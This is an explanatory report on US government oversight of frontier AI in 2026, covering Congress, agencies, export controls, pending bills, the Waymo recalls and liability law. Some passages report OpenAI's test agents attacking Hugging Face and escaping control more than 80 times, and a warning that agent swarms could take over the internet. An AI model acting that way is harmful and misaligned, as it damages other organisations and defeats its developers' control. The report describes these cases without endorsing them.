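# Government oversight of AI in the United States: Congress, federal agencies and safety organisations

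## Who oversees AI in the United States and what powers they have

Congress, federal agencies and the states oversee the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems in the United States. Most of the debate about this oversight concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the few companies that train them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. As of early December 2026, the country has no comprehensive federal law on the safety of these models. Oversight relies instead on older statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes, presidential orders, voluntary agreements between companies and agencies, and a handful of state laws.

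### The four powers

In Washington, "oversight" usually means Congress checking on the executive branch. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) defines it as the review, monitoring and supervision of federal agencies and their policies, and says its lessons generally apply to private companies as well. In debates about AI, people use the word both for agencies watching developers and for Congress watching agencies.

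Oversight of frontier models consists of four powers: finding out what developers are doing, judging whether it is acceptable, setting rules for it, and stopping it. A body may have one of these powers without the others. For example, an office may test a model and find it dangerous, but the company can still release it unless a law lets the government hold back the release. An official who can stop a model may have to rely on someone else's account of what it can do.

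Two of the most important federal bodies overseeing AI are in the Commerce Department. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), now called NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, tests models by agreement with their developers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls. The National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, gained a role in AI oversight in June 2026. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive conduct by businesses, including AI companies.

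| Body | Find out | Judge | Set rules | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | Hearings, subpoenas | Hearings, committee reports | Statutes | Only by statute |
| NSA | Early access, if the developer agrees | Classified tests of hacking ability | Decides which models count as "covered" | No |
| CAISI | Access by agreement | Tests of models | Voluntary standards only | No |
| BIS | Licence applications | Weighs risks to national security | Export controls | Licence requirements, on disputed legal ground |
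| FTC | Demands for company records | Cases on unfair or deceptive conduct | Trade rules | Orders against unlawful practices |
| California and New York | Reports that state law requires | State officials and courts | State statutes | Mainly fines |

Federal testers see a frontier model before its release only if the developer lets them. Several bills would fill some of the gaps in federal oversight, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes three with sponsors from both parties. A bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require large developers to publish their safety frameworks. Another, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Energy Department test advanced models. The third, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department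 of Homeland Security order shutdowns.

### How a bill becomes law

A statute is the strongest tool Congress has, because it can bind both companies and agencies, but it is also the hardest to use. A member introduces a bill, and the chamber refers it to the committee that handles its subject. The committee's chair decides which bills get any attention. A favoured bill may get a hearing, at which officials, companies and outside groups testify. The committee may then hold a markup, a meeting at which members vote on amendments and on sending the bill to the full chamber, but most bills never reach a markup.

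In the House, the majority party's leaders largely control what reaches the floor. They can bring up a bill with 40 minutes of debate and no amendments, which then needs two thirds of the votes to pass, or have the Rules Committee set terms that let it pass by a simple majority. The Senate has no such shortcut, and opponents can filibuster, or prolong debate to prevent a vote, until three fifths of the Senate (usually 60 of its 100 members) agree to limit it. Both chambers must pass the same text. The president then has ten days, excluding Sundays, to sign or veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) calls successful overrides rare, so Congress usually has to accommodate the president's view long before a final vote.

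Democrats take the majority in both chambers in January 2027, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), but a majority alone cannot overcome a filibuster or a veto by President Donald Trump. Bills also lapse at the end of each two-year Congress, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any AI bills still pending.

### Where agencies get their powers

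An agency has only the authority that Congress gives it. *Congress's Authority to Influence and Control Executive Branch Agencies* (Garvey and Stiff, 2023) describes four ways Congress shapes what an agency does: by setting its structure, powers, procedures and funding. When Congress delegates a power, the Supreme Court requires an "intelligible principle", a reasonable standard to guide how the agency uses it, and for decades the Court has accepted very broad ones. To issue or repeal a binding rule, an agency must normally publish a proposal, take public comments and explain its decision.

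In June 2026 the Commerce Department stretched an older export-control statute to cover AI models. On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could have access to its Mythos and Fable models. That included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not shut out only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), traces the letter to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and to a regulation on goods that might reach foreign military intelligence services.

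Commerce has fairly regularly sent letters of this type to chip companies about particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). This letter was new in its breadth and in treating access to a model over the internet as an export. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS had said that remote access to software, without a transfer of the underlying technology or code, was not an export. A bill to give BIS power over remote access was still pending in Congress, which is at least some evidence that legislators thought BIS lacked that power. One of Anthropic's customers sued, arguing that the order went beyond the statute. Commerce lifted the controls at the end of June after Anthropic agreed to conditions that, DW reported, included proactively detecting and addressing security risks. That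 ended the shutdown but did not settle how far the 2018 act reaches.

Congress could once make an agency more independent of the president by putting a commission in charge and letting the president dismiss commissioners only for cause, such as neglect of duty. The FTC worked this way until June 29, 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down the protection. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the president can now likely dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions without cause. The same would probably be true of a new AI commission with power to make and enforce rules.

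### What Congress can do without a new law

Congress can monitor how agencies use their powers. The June letter prompted some of this oversight. Within a week, Rep. Liccardo's office released a letter to Lutnick about the implications for other AI systems (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Under questioning at a House budget hearing in July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said that other agencies had not reviewed the action and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported. Neither the letter to Lutnick nor the hearing could reverse the action, but they made facts public, which is often the most that such tools achieve.

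A single congressional committee can issue a subpoena, which legally requires the recipient, whether an official or a company, to respond. The Senate can also refuse to confirm the president's nominees for senior posts. Congress most regularly influences agencies through their budgets, although this requires legislation. It decides how much an agency may spend and can forbid spending on a particular activity, as it has done with some enforcement of federal marijuana law. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 1983, neither chamber has been able to overrule an agency's decision on its own.

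### Executive orders

An executive order is a written directive from the president. It can have the force of law, but only if it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated. It needs no vote, so a president can act in days. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) explains that a successor can undo it just as fast. Within weeks of taking office, Bill Clinton, George W. Bush and Barack Obama each revoked a predecessor's order on what federal contractors must tell workers about their union rights.

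AI policy has already been through one such reversal. On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the first broad federal attempt to oversee frontier models. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute on industry and national defence, to require companies to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, how they were protecting it, and what their safety tests had found. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed turning the reporting duty into a regular rule but had not finalised it. If it had, the new administration would have needed a new round of public notice and comment to repeal the rule, whereas repealing a statute would have required an act of Congress.

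Trump's order of June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up voluntary government access to some models before release and disclaims any mandatory licensing. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that the president had to include the disclaimer because the order invoked no statute that could support a permit system. This seems legally correct, but the export letter ten days later showed that the government can apply considerable pressure without a permit system.

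### Preemption, licensing and incident reporting

Federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption. Congress can set a federal floor, which lets states impose stricter rules, or a ceiling, which forbids them. New York and California are among the states that have passed laws on frontier models, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The Obernolte–Trahan bill would block state laws on AI development for three years. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak.

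Licensing means that a company needs the government's permission before it trains or releases a model. It is usually compared to the regulation of medicines, and some Trump administration officials spoke of an "FDA for AI" before the June order ruled it out, according to Tech Policy Press. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, nonetheless calls the arrangement that followed a de facto licensing system. An export licence is legally different because it governs who may receive a product, although in Anthropic's case the practical effect was to take the product away from everyone.

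Incident reporting means telling the authorities when an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, or escapes control. It can be mandatory or voluntary. Political scientists distinguish "police patrol" oversight, in which the overseer looks for problems, from "fire alarm" oversight, in which others alert the overseer. Testing models is an example of the first kind and incident reporting of the second. Under a voluntary system, the company whose model caused the problem decides whether to report it.

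### Safety organisations

Several kinds of non-governmental organisations work on severe AI risks. None can compel a developer to do anything, so their influence depends on access, expertise, publicity or money.

METR, a research nonprofit in California, tests models, mainly to measure what they can do on their own over long tasks. It has access to unreleased systems only when a developer allows it. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) does legal research. Its paper *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* considers whether the Senate's power to confirm senior officials needs rethinking once an AI system can do the work of a whole bureaucracy. LawAI also takes positions. According to LawAI, a member of its staff said at a public panel that voluntary company reports had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory incident reporting with power to investigate.

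Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbies Congress and comments on policy. When the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI, the group's president, Brad Carson, welcomed the survival of the institute's core mission, as MacKenzie reported for the group. Public First Action funds election campaigns, partly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Carson, a former Democratic member of Congress, also helped to found Public First.

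### From the 2023 order to the 2026 midterms

- **October 2023:** Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- **January 2025:** Trump revokes it.
- **June 2025:** Lutnick re-establishes the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI, by NIST's account.
- **June 2026:** Trump signs the order on voluntary early access. Ten days later Commerce restricts Anthropic's models.
- **August 2026:** The White House finalises its voluntary testing framework but does not publish it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September.
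- **November 2026:** Democrats win control of both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections.

There are six competing positions on what should come next. House Speaker Mike Johnson favours the lightest approach, in which AI companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate", and others in this camp would add modest national rules. A related view is that existing agencies and liability law can provide most of the oversight needed; Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert, told Newsweek that restraints might come through product liability and stronger export controls. The Trump administration has set up a security review led by the White House. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act want a federal statute with disclosure duties, audits and emergency orders. Defenders of state authority want California, New York and other states to remain free to set stricter rules than Washington does.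 Senator Bernie Sanders would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence (systems that far surpass human abilities). Others who share his alarm would allow the most advanced models only under licence.

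## The case for light national rules and voluntary cooperation

Supporters of light national rules want AI companies to police themselves, share their models with government testers by agreement, and follow one modest federal standard instead of many state ones. The Trump administration holds roughly this view, as do Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, much of the AI industry and several free-market think tanks. They do not generally claim that AI is harmless. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons, 2026), written for one of those think tanks, the American Enterprise Institute, calls the risks of powerful AI real but argues that government approval of new models would add little security and damage innovation and competition.

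Supporters of this approach argue that rules written today will suit future models poorly, that compliance costs protect large companies from small ones, that delay helps China, that good standards develop through practice, and that a government that can block a release will use that power for political ends. Most of these arguments are stronger against licensing than against a duty to disclose information.

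### What supporters would do instead

Voluntary testing already exists. Anthropic and OpenAI have let CAISI test models before release since 2024, and in May 2026 other leading labs agreed to do the same. In *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, Loesel (2026) backs a proposal that labs share any model with materially new capabilities a few weeks before release, which would require no new law.

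On September 29, 2026, Elon Musk, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with Trump at the White House. They promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to check that the controls work, and a board committee to review the auditor's reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

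The industry's main request to Congress is a single national framework in place of state AI laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes this as the goal of Leading the Future, a super PAC whose funders include Brockman and the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The industry argues that fifty sets of rules would slow development and give China an edge. But a national framework could be strict or nearly empty, so agreeing to have one leaves most of the disagreement over its contents unresolved. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would block state laws on AI development, yet it drew opposition from industry groups as well as civil society and labour, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

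Cruz's SANDBOX Act would loosen federal rules. A company could ask an agency to waive or modify a regulation for an AI product for up to two years. It would have to explain the product's benefits, the foreseeable risks and how it would reduce them. If harm occurred, it would have 72 hours to notify regulators, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Unveils SANDBOX Act to Ease Federal AI Rules*. If the agency refused the request, the company could appeal to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which would have the final say. That office could renew a waiver four times, for ten years in total. It would also send Congress an annual list of regulations to repeal or amend, which Congress could approve by simple majorities, with no filibuster.

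The office could not waive statutes or state laws, or take away consumers' existing rights to sue (Kraus, *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, 2026). But the consumer group Public Citizen objects that companies would get waivers automatically if an agency failed to act in time (Biometric Update, *US lawmaker advances new AI regulation bill amid battles over oversight*). An understaffed agency could end up waiving its own rules this way.

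Cruz introduced the bill on September 10, 2025. It was referred that day to the committee he chairs, and LegisLetter's *S. 2750* lists no action since. The bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first, and Cruz will also lose the chair then.

The bill would also change little for frontier models themselves, because there are few federal rules on training or releasing them that it could waive. Business groups have mostly asked for relief from rules on particular uses of AI. The US Chamber of Commerce, for example, wants to relax the requirement that lenders explain why they refused someone credit, which is hard to do when they use a model that nobody fully understands.

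### Rules and changing technology

Lyons distinguishes between measurable risk and uncertainty. A drug has a fixed chemistry, so a regulator can measure its dangers. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of parameters and a nearly unlimited range of inputs, so nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong, let alone estimate the probabilities. Even developers with full access to their models cannot eliminate hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. An official safety certificate would therefore give, at most, a false sense of security.

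This is a good argument against certificates but a much weaker one against reporting. If a government cannot predict how a model will behave, it has more reason to find out how the model has behaved so far. The same uncertainty limits the companies' own tests, on which the voluntary approach depends. A law can also require a company to publish its own safety plan, which the company can revise as its models change, instead of specifying a technical test.

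Supporters have better evidence from older regulations. Many transport rules, for instance, assume a human driver and could hold back autonomous vehicles. But as Kraus says, self-driving cars arguably need new standards rather than none, and the SANDBOX Act does not favour adapting a rule over scrapping it.

### Compliance costs and large companies

Lyons sees licensing as a barrier to entry because a company such as OpenAI can more easily afford to get a model approved than a start-up can. Lyons says economists were less surprised than most when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for a licensing scheme in 2023. Licensing could also make products more alike, since every company would have to meet the same requirements.

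The usual answer is to exempt small developers. Biden's 2023 order did this with a computing threshold, and the Obernolte–Trahan bill covers only large developers. A start-up that trains a small model, or builds an app on someone else's, would have no obligations under either. Exemptions resolve most of the objection for small companies, but they do less for a company about to cross the threshold, which would take on the full cost just as it began to compete with the leaders. Still, a company that can pay for a training run that large can probably afford to write reports about it. Waiting months for a licence would be a heavier burden, because established rivals would be earning money from their existing models in the meantime.

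The industry's behaviour is mixed evidence on whether strict rules protect the largest companies. If they did, those companies should want them, and some of their leaders do ask for more oversight. But OpenAI's president helps to fund a super PAC that opposes lawmakers who favour tougher rules.

Evidence on actual costs is limited. Kraus cites a 2025 survey in which 59% of small European tech businesses developing AI said that government regulation had delayed their products, compared with 44% of US-based developers. Supporters of light rules would expect this difference, but a trade association commissioned the survey, and the percentages do not show how long the delays lasted or what they cost. The figures also cover government regulation in general, and the United States had no comprehensive AI law in 2025, so many of the American delays probably came from rules unrelated to frontier safety.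 The survey is a poor guide to what a frontier developer would pay to publish a safety plan or report an incident.

### Competition with China

Trump's main argument against new rules is competition with China. "Whoever wins AI wins," the president told reporters in Ireland on September 13 (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). Cruz has warned that if China's AI industry leads the world, state surveillance and coercion could displace freedom.

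How much this should count against a rule depends on the size of the American lead and how long the rule would delay American companies. Trump said in late September that "we're leading by a lot", but he was not citing a measurement. With a large lead, companies could stay ahead despite some delay, but if the lead is small, even a month could matter.

Some rules would delay a release much more than others. An approval process could hold back a model for as long as officials took to decide. Publishing a safety plan or reporting an incident need not delay a release, although it takes staff time and could help competitors if it revealed technical details. Loesel, who opposes mandatory review, is willing to give government testers a few weeks with a model before its release. This suggests that at least some supporters of light rules think a short period of testing is compatible with staying ahead.

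Some regulation is meant to strengthen the American position. Kraus cites Senator Tom Cotton's proposal to require location tracking in advanced AI chips, which would help enforce export controls. In November the Commerce Department issued a licensing rule on advanced chips that covers data centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries. The aim is to stop Chinese companies from using American-designed chips remotely, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). The administration evidently objects more to slowing American developers than to regulation in general.

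### Standards that grow out of practice

Lyons sees Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model as an example of self-policing. In April 2026 the company announced that its own tests had shown the model could find and exploit security flaws throughout the digital economy. Although no law required it, Anthropic held back a public release and gave access to a small group of companies, including Amazon and Google, so that they could improve their defences. Lyons expects reputation, commercial interest and lawsuits to encourage similar conduct, and industry standards to emerge from experience. OpenAI also showed some restraint in September, when it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns.

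These cases show that companies sometimes hold back voluntarily, but not that they reliably will, and the record since Lyons wrote in May is mixed. In July, OpenAI models carried out a cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet and could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (Boak, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). Learning from accidents works well when they are small and frequent, but it is a bad way to learn about a disaster on that scale.

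Cruz also points to the 1990s, when the Clinton administration let the private sector lead on the internet and the United States went on to produce far more global technology companies than Europe. Kraus replies that American policy was less hands-off than Cruz suggests, since the same period brought an antitrust case against Microsoft and a children's online privacy law. Most major European technology laws also came after the American companies were already dominant, so they cannot fully explain the gap. But Kraus thinks Cruz has a point about fragmentation, because a European company that wants to expand must deal with 27 sets of rules where no EU-wide policy exists. That supports a single national standard, though not necessarily a light one.

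### Political leverage

A government that can block a model's release can also set conditions for allowing it. Loesel offers China as a warning. In 2022 it began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms, and in 2023 it added security assessments for public generative AI services. Regulators came to withhold approval until a model's ideology satisfied them, and registration became licensing. An American administration might ask for safeguards against cyberweapons, and a later one might use the same power to demand to know why a model disagrees with federal policy.

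This is probably the best of the five arguments, and it should worry supporters of licensing whichever party is in power. But the government has leverage even without a licensing law, as the June export controls on Anthropic showed. In September Trump boasted of having stopped the company from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. A statute with clear criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal might leave less room for favouritism than improvised pressure. The SANDBOX Act raises a similar concern because it would let a White House office grant or refuse exemptions of up to ten years, which the office could use to bargain with companies.

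### How supporters have moved

Trump's statements changed repeatedly during the autumn of 2026. On September 13 he conceded that "we can put guardrails" on AI but blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the warnings about it. The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On September 29 he promised never to stifle the technology, then signed the accord with the companies, which says it "may make sense to codify" its steps into law over time.

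Public opinion may help explain the accord. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said slowing AI development would be good, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

Trump sounded more open to regulation after Democrats won the midterms. In an interview with CBS's *60 Minutes*, he did not object to guardrails and offered to work with Democrats on safeguards, as long as the United States did not become a distant second to China. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) noted in its account of the interview, *特朗普称AI风险可控 不介意设监管护栏但不愿落后中国*, that the kind of safeguards remained unclear.

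On November 19 Trump spoke to foreign leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Business Standard quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", while Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) gives the phrase as "globalist regulation". The first wording would rule out a strong domestic law, and the second mainly rejects international governance. In both versions Trump also opposes "anything to control and stifle" the technology, so neither is an offer to legislate.

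Several company leaders have gone further than the president. Amodei, Altman and Musk all called for greater government oversight in September, although Boak quotes Altman as wanting the government's help with international coordination in particular. The leaders of Google, Meta and Nvidia made a much weaker commitment when they signed the accord, accepting that its steps might one day become law.

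By then, Senate negotiators were discussing much stronger rules. Their draft would override state AI laws, as the industry wants, but it would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). To get their single national standard under this draft, supporters of light rules would have to accept the veto over releases that Loesel warns against.

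## The case for relying on existing agencies and liability law

Some people who oppose a new AI regulator don't want fewer rules, but would have existing agencies and courts oversee AI mainly where it is used. The agency that reviews medical devices would check AI that reads X-rays, the road-safety regulator would oversee driverless cars, and courts would make companies pay for the harm they cause. Congress would give these agencies more staff and better tools instead of setting up a regulator of AI models. Supporters argue that the danger of a general-purpose model depends largely on who uses it and for what, and that an agency with decades of experience with hospitals or roads can judge this better than a new office of AI specialists.

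Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give the fullest recent statement of this outlook in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, an essay that launched their research organisation, STABL. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will change more slowly, which will limit how quickly AI has effects. As a sign of AI's present limits, they cite a test in which expert reviewers rejected research papers written by AI agents. If they are right, much of the risk arises when a hospital, bank or power company adopts a model, so officials have time to prepare and can intervene at that point.

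Kapoor and colleagues also want institutions to change, unlike defenders of the status quo. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up the discovery of drugs, but clinical trials would still take years, so they ask how to make drug testing faster, perhaps by doing more of it in computer simulations. Making testing faster is quite different from waiving the rules that sector oversight depends on, as Senator Cruz's SANDBOX Act would allow.

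Their other main proposal is resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so controls on a few leading developers cannot be enough. Narayanan and Kapoor gave an example in an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute). A model cannot detect whether a persuasive email it writes will be used for marketing or for a scam, but email providers can scan for scams whoever wrote them. Resilience matters most in systems such as power grids. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that operators of American critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can guard against the risks.

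### What three agencies can already do

The FTC has the widest reach, because its bans on deceptive and unfair practices apply to almost any business. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial harm that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. Both bans cover AI even though neither mentions it. In September 2025 the commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children.

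The FTC has less power to punish, because it generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of these broad bans. It can also reverse its own orders. In December 2025 it cancelled one it had imposed a year earlier on Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, partly because it thought the order burdened innovation.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep many medical devices, including software, off the market until it has reviewed them. Since 2022 it has also been able to approve a plan for future changes along with the device, so that a company can update an algorithm within agreed limits without applying again. This partly answers Lyons's complaint that regulators cannot keep up with changing models. But the FDA's authority depends on what the maker intends the product to do. Software sold to detect strokes is a medical device, while a general chatbot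 that people ask about chest pain usually is not. In January 2026 the agency issued guidance that lets more software that advises doctors reach the market without review.

Car manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, without advance approval from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The agency intervenes when a safety defect comes to light. The manufacturer must then report the defect, fix it free of charge and keep the agency informed for years afterwards. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had fixed a fault involving school buses.

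### Waymo's recalls and the freeway ban

In 2025, Waymo's cars would stop for a school bus and then move off while its red lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo owns its cars, so it can carry out a recall very quickly by updating their software or limiting where they drive. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo slowed for a flooded road but did not stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the company restricted driving that same day in places and weather with a high risk of flooding. It then recalled 3,791 vehicles while it worked on a permanent fix.

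Roadworks proved harder. In April and May, Waymo cars entered closed freeway construction zones 13 times, six in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area, where they drove between the cones. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software sometimes failed to recognise the zone and sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. The company restricted freeway driving the day after the Bay Area incidents, but took another three weeks to decide on a recall. It updated the cars between June 16 and June 29 and began to resume freeway driving on June 25. NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), requires eight quarterly progress reports and then three annual ones.

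Closed-lane incidents continued after the fix. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9. In one of them, three cars drove into active roadworks near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another Waymo tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and video of it spread widely, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

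On November 11 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo paused freeway driving elsewhere too, and on November 19 it filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned officers directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had already updated the software. The other concerned closed lanes, and the only remedy so far is to keep the cars off freeways. Waymo said the closed-lane incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

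California could act because Waymo needs state permits to test and run driverless cars. The Department of Motor Vehicles restricted those permits only for freeways, so the company could keep providing more than half a million trips a week on other streets. *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) explains that Waymo must show its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before they can return. Kapoor and colleagues consider self-driving cars safer than human drivers and give resistance to them as an example of protecting the status quo for its own sake. A ban limited to freeways, with stated conditions for lifting it, is much less open to that criticism than a general ban.

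On the whole, sector oversight worked fairly well here. The state acted within a week of the November 5 incident, on the activity that had caused the trouble, before anyone was hurt. But its power came from a permit, a form of licensing, though for a use of AI rather than the training of a model. NHTSA had to rely much more on Waymo to find the faults, decide when to recall the cars and design the fixes. At least one of those fixes failed, and a second may have. Most of the school-bus violations under investigation happened after the software update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

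Driverless taxis are also unusually easy to oversee. One company owns the whole fleet and can change it overnight, and the cars' mistakes happen on public roads, where people film them. A general-purpose model may be built into thousands of products that different businesses control, and some of its mistakes will leave no visible trace.

### How liability deters harm, and where it fails

Liability law can cover harms that no agency foresaw. A victim can sue a company for negligence (failing to take reasonable care) or, in many states, for selling a defective product, even if the company was careful. The prospect of paying damages gives a company reason to take precautions that cost less than the harm they are likely to prevent. The company also chooses the precautions, which is useful when it understands the technology better than officials do.

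This incentive weakens when the harm is larger than the company can pay for. Suppose a firm with $100 million in assets has a model with a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage. Better security, at $5 million a year, would cut the chance to 0.2%. That would prevent $8 million in expected damage each year (0.8% of $1 billion), so society should want the firm to buy it. But the firm can lose only its $100 million, so the extra security reduces its owners' expected losses by only $0.8 million a year, and they have no financial reason to buy it. If the accident happened, the victims would not be compensated for the other $900 million.

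The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the "judgment-proof problem". It could affect large firms as well as small ones. The leading AI developers could pay $1 billion, but Anthropic's chief executive has warned of damage in the hundreds of billions, which could bankrupt almost any company.

Compulsory insurance could restore the incentive. In the example, a fair premium for $1 billion of cover would be $10 million a year without the extra security and $2 million with it, so spending $5 million on security would save the firm $8 million in premiums. This works only if the insurer can check the firm's security and estimate the odds of an accident. Insurers usually estimate odds from past claims, and there are few or none for the worst AI accidents.

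Victims may also be unable to prove that a particular model caused their loss, or the developer may blame the business that deployed it. If victims could trace only half of such accidents to the firm in the example, its expected cost would halve again. The law is unsettled too. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim against the chatbot company Character.AI to go ahead, treating its app as a product, but other courts need not agree.

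### Models still inside the company

The main objection to this approach is that no sector agency has clear authority over how a company trains a model or uses it internally. The FDA's authority covers medical devices, NHTSA's covers vehicles, and CAISI needs the developer's consent. The July attack on Hugging Face is strong evidence that this gap matters, because it came from experimental models that OpenAI was still testing. No hospital or bank had adopted them, so the slow pace of adoption, which is central to Kapoor and colleagues' argument, offered no protection.

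Supporters can reply that general laws reach further than sector-specific ones. On November 16 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which legislators did not write with AI in mind. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, while assuring the public that it had strict controls. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards and that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major lab has identified.

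These are allegations, and the legal theory is new for AI. Public nuisance suits have had mixed results in other industries. California courts made paint companies pay towards removing lead paint from homes, but Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids. The FTC has also had mixed results in court over cybersecurity. A federal appeals court accepted in 2015 that poor cybersecurity can be an unfair practice, but in 2018 another appeals court struck down an FTC order requiring a laboratory to have "reasonable" security, because the order was too vague to enforce. An order requiring an AI developer only to test its models safely might fail for the same reason.

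Timing is a bigger weakness of this approach than legal theory. Bonta sued four months after the attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but has answered subpoenas with little beyond public information and redacted messages. Existing law can punish dangerous testing and perhaps correct it, but it gives no agency the job of looking for it before it causes harm. Congress could give that job to the FTC or another existing body. This would avoid the cost of building a new agency, but it would still mean regulating models, which the sector approach was supposed to make unnecessary.

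### Staff and budgets since 2025

Strengthening existing agencies would mean reversing recent policy, because all three faced cuts in 2025. In February the FDA dismissed medical device reviewers, including some who worked on AI, and within days asked many of them to return. In March the health department announced 3,500 more job cuts at the agency, but said they would spare reviewers and inspectors.

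The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, planned to reduce its staff from about 1,300 to about 1,100, and the administration asked Congress to cut the commission's budget from roughly $426 million to $384 million. Reuters reported in 2025 that NHTSA was due to lose more than a quarter of its employees through a voluntary departure programme. Earlier dismissals had removed some of its few specialists in automated driving.

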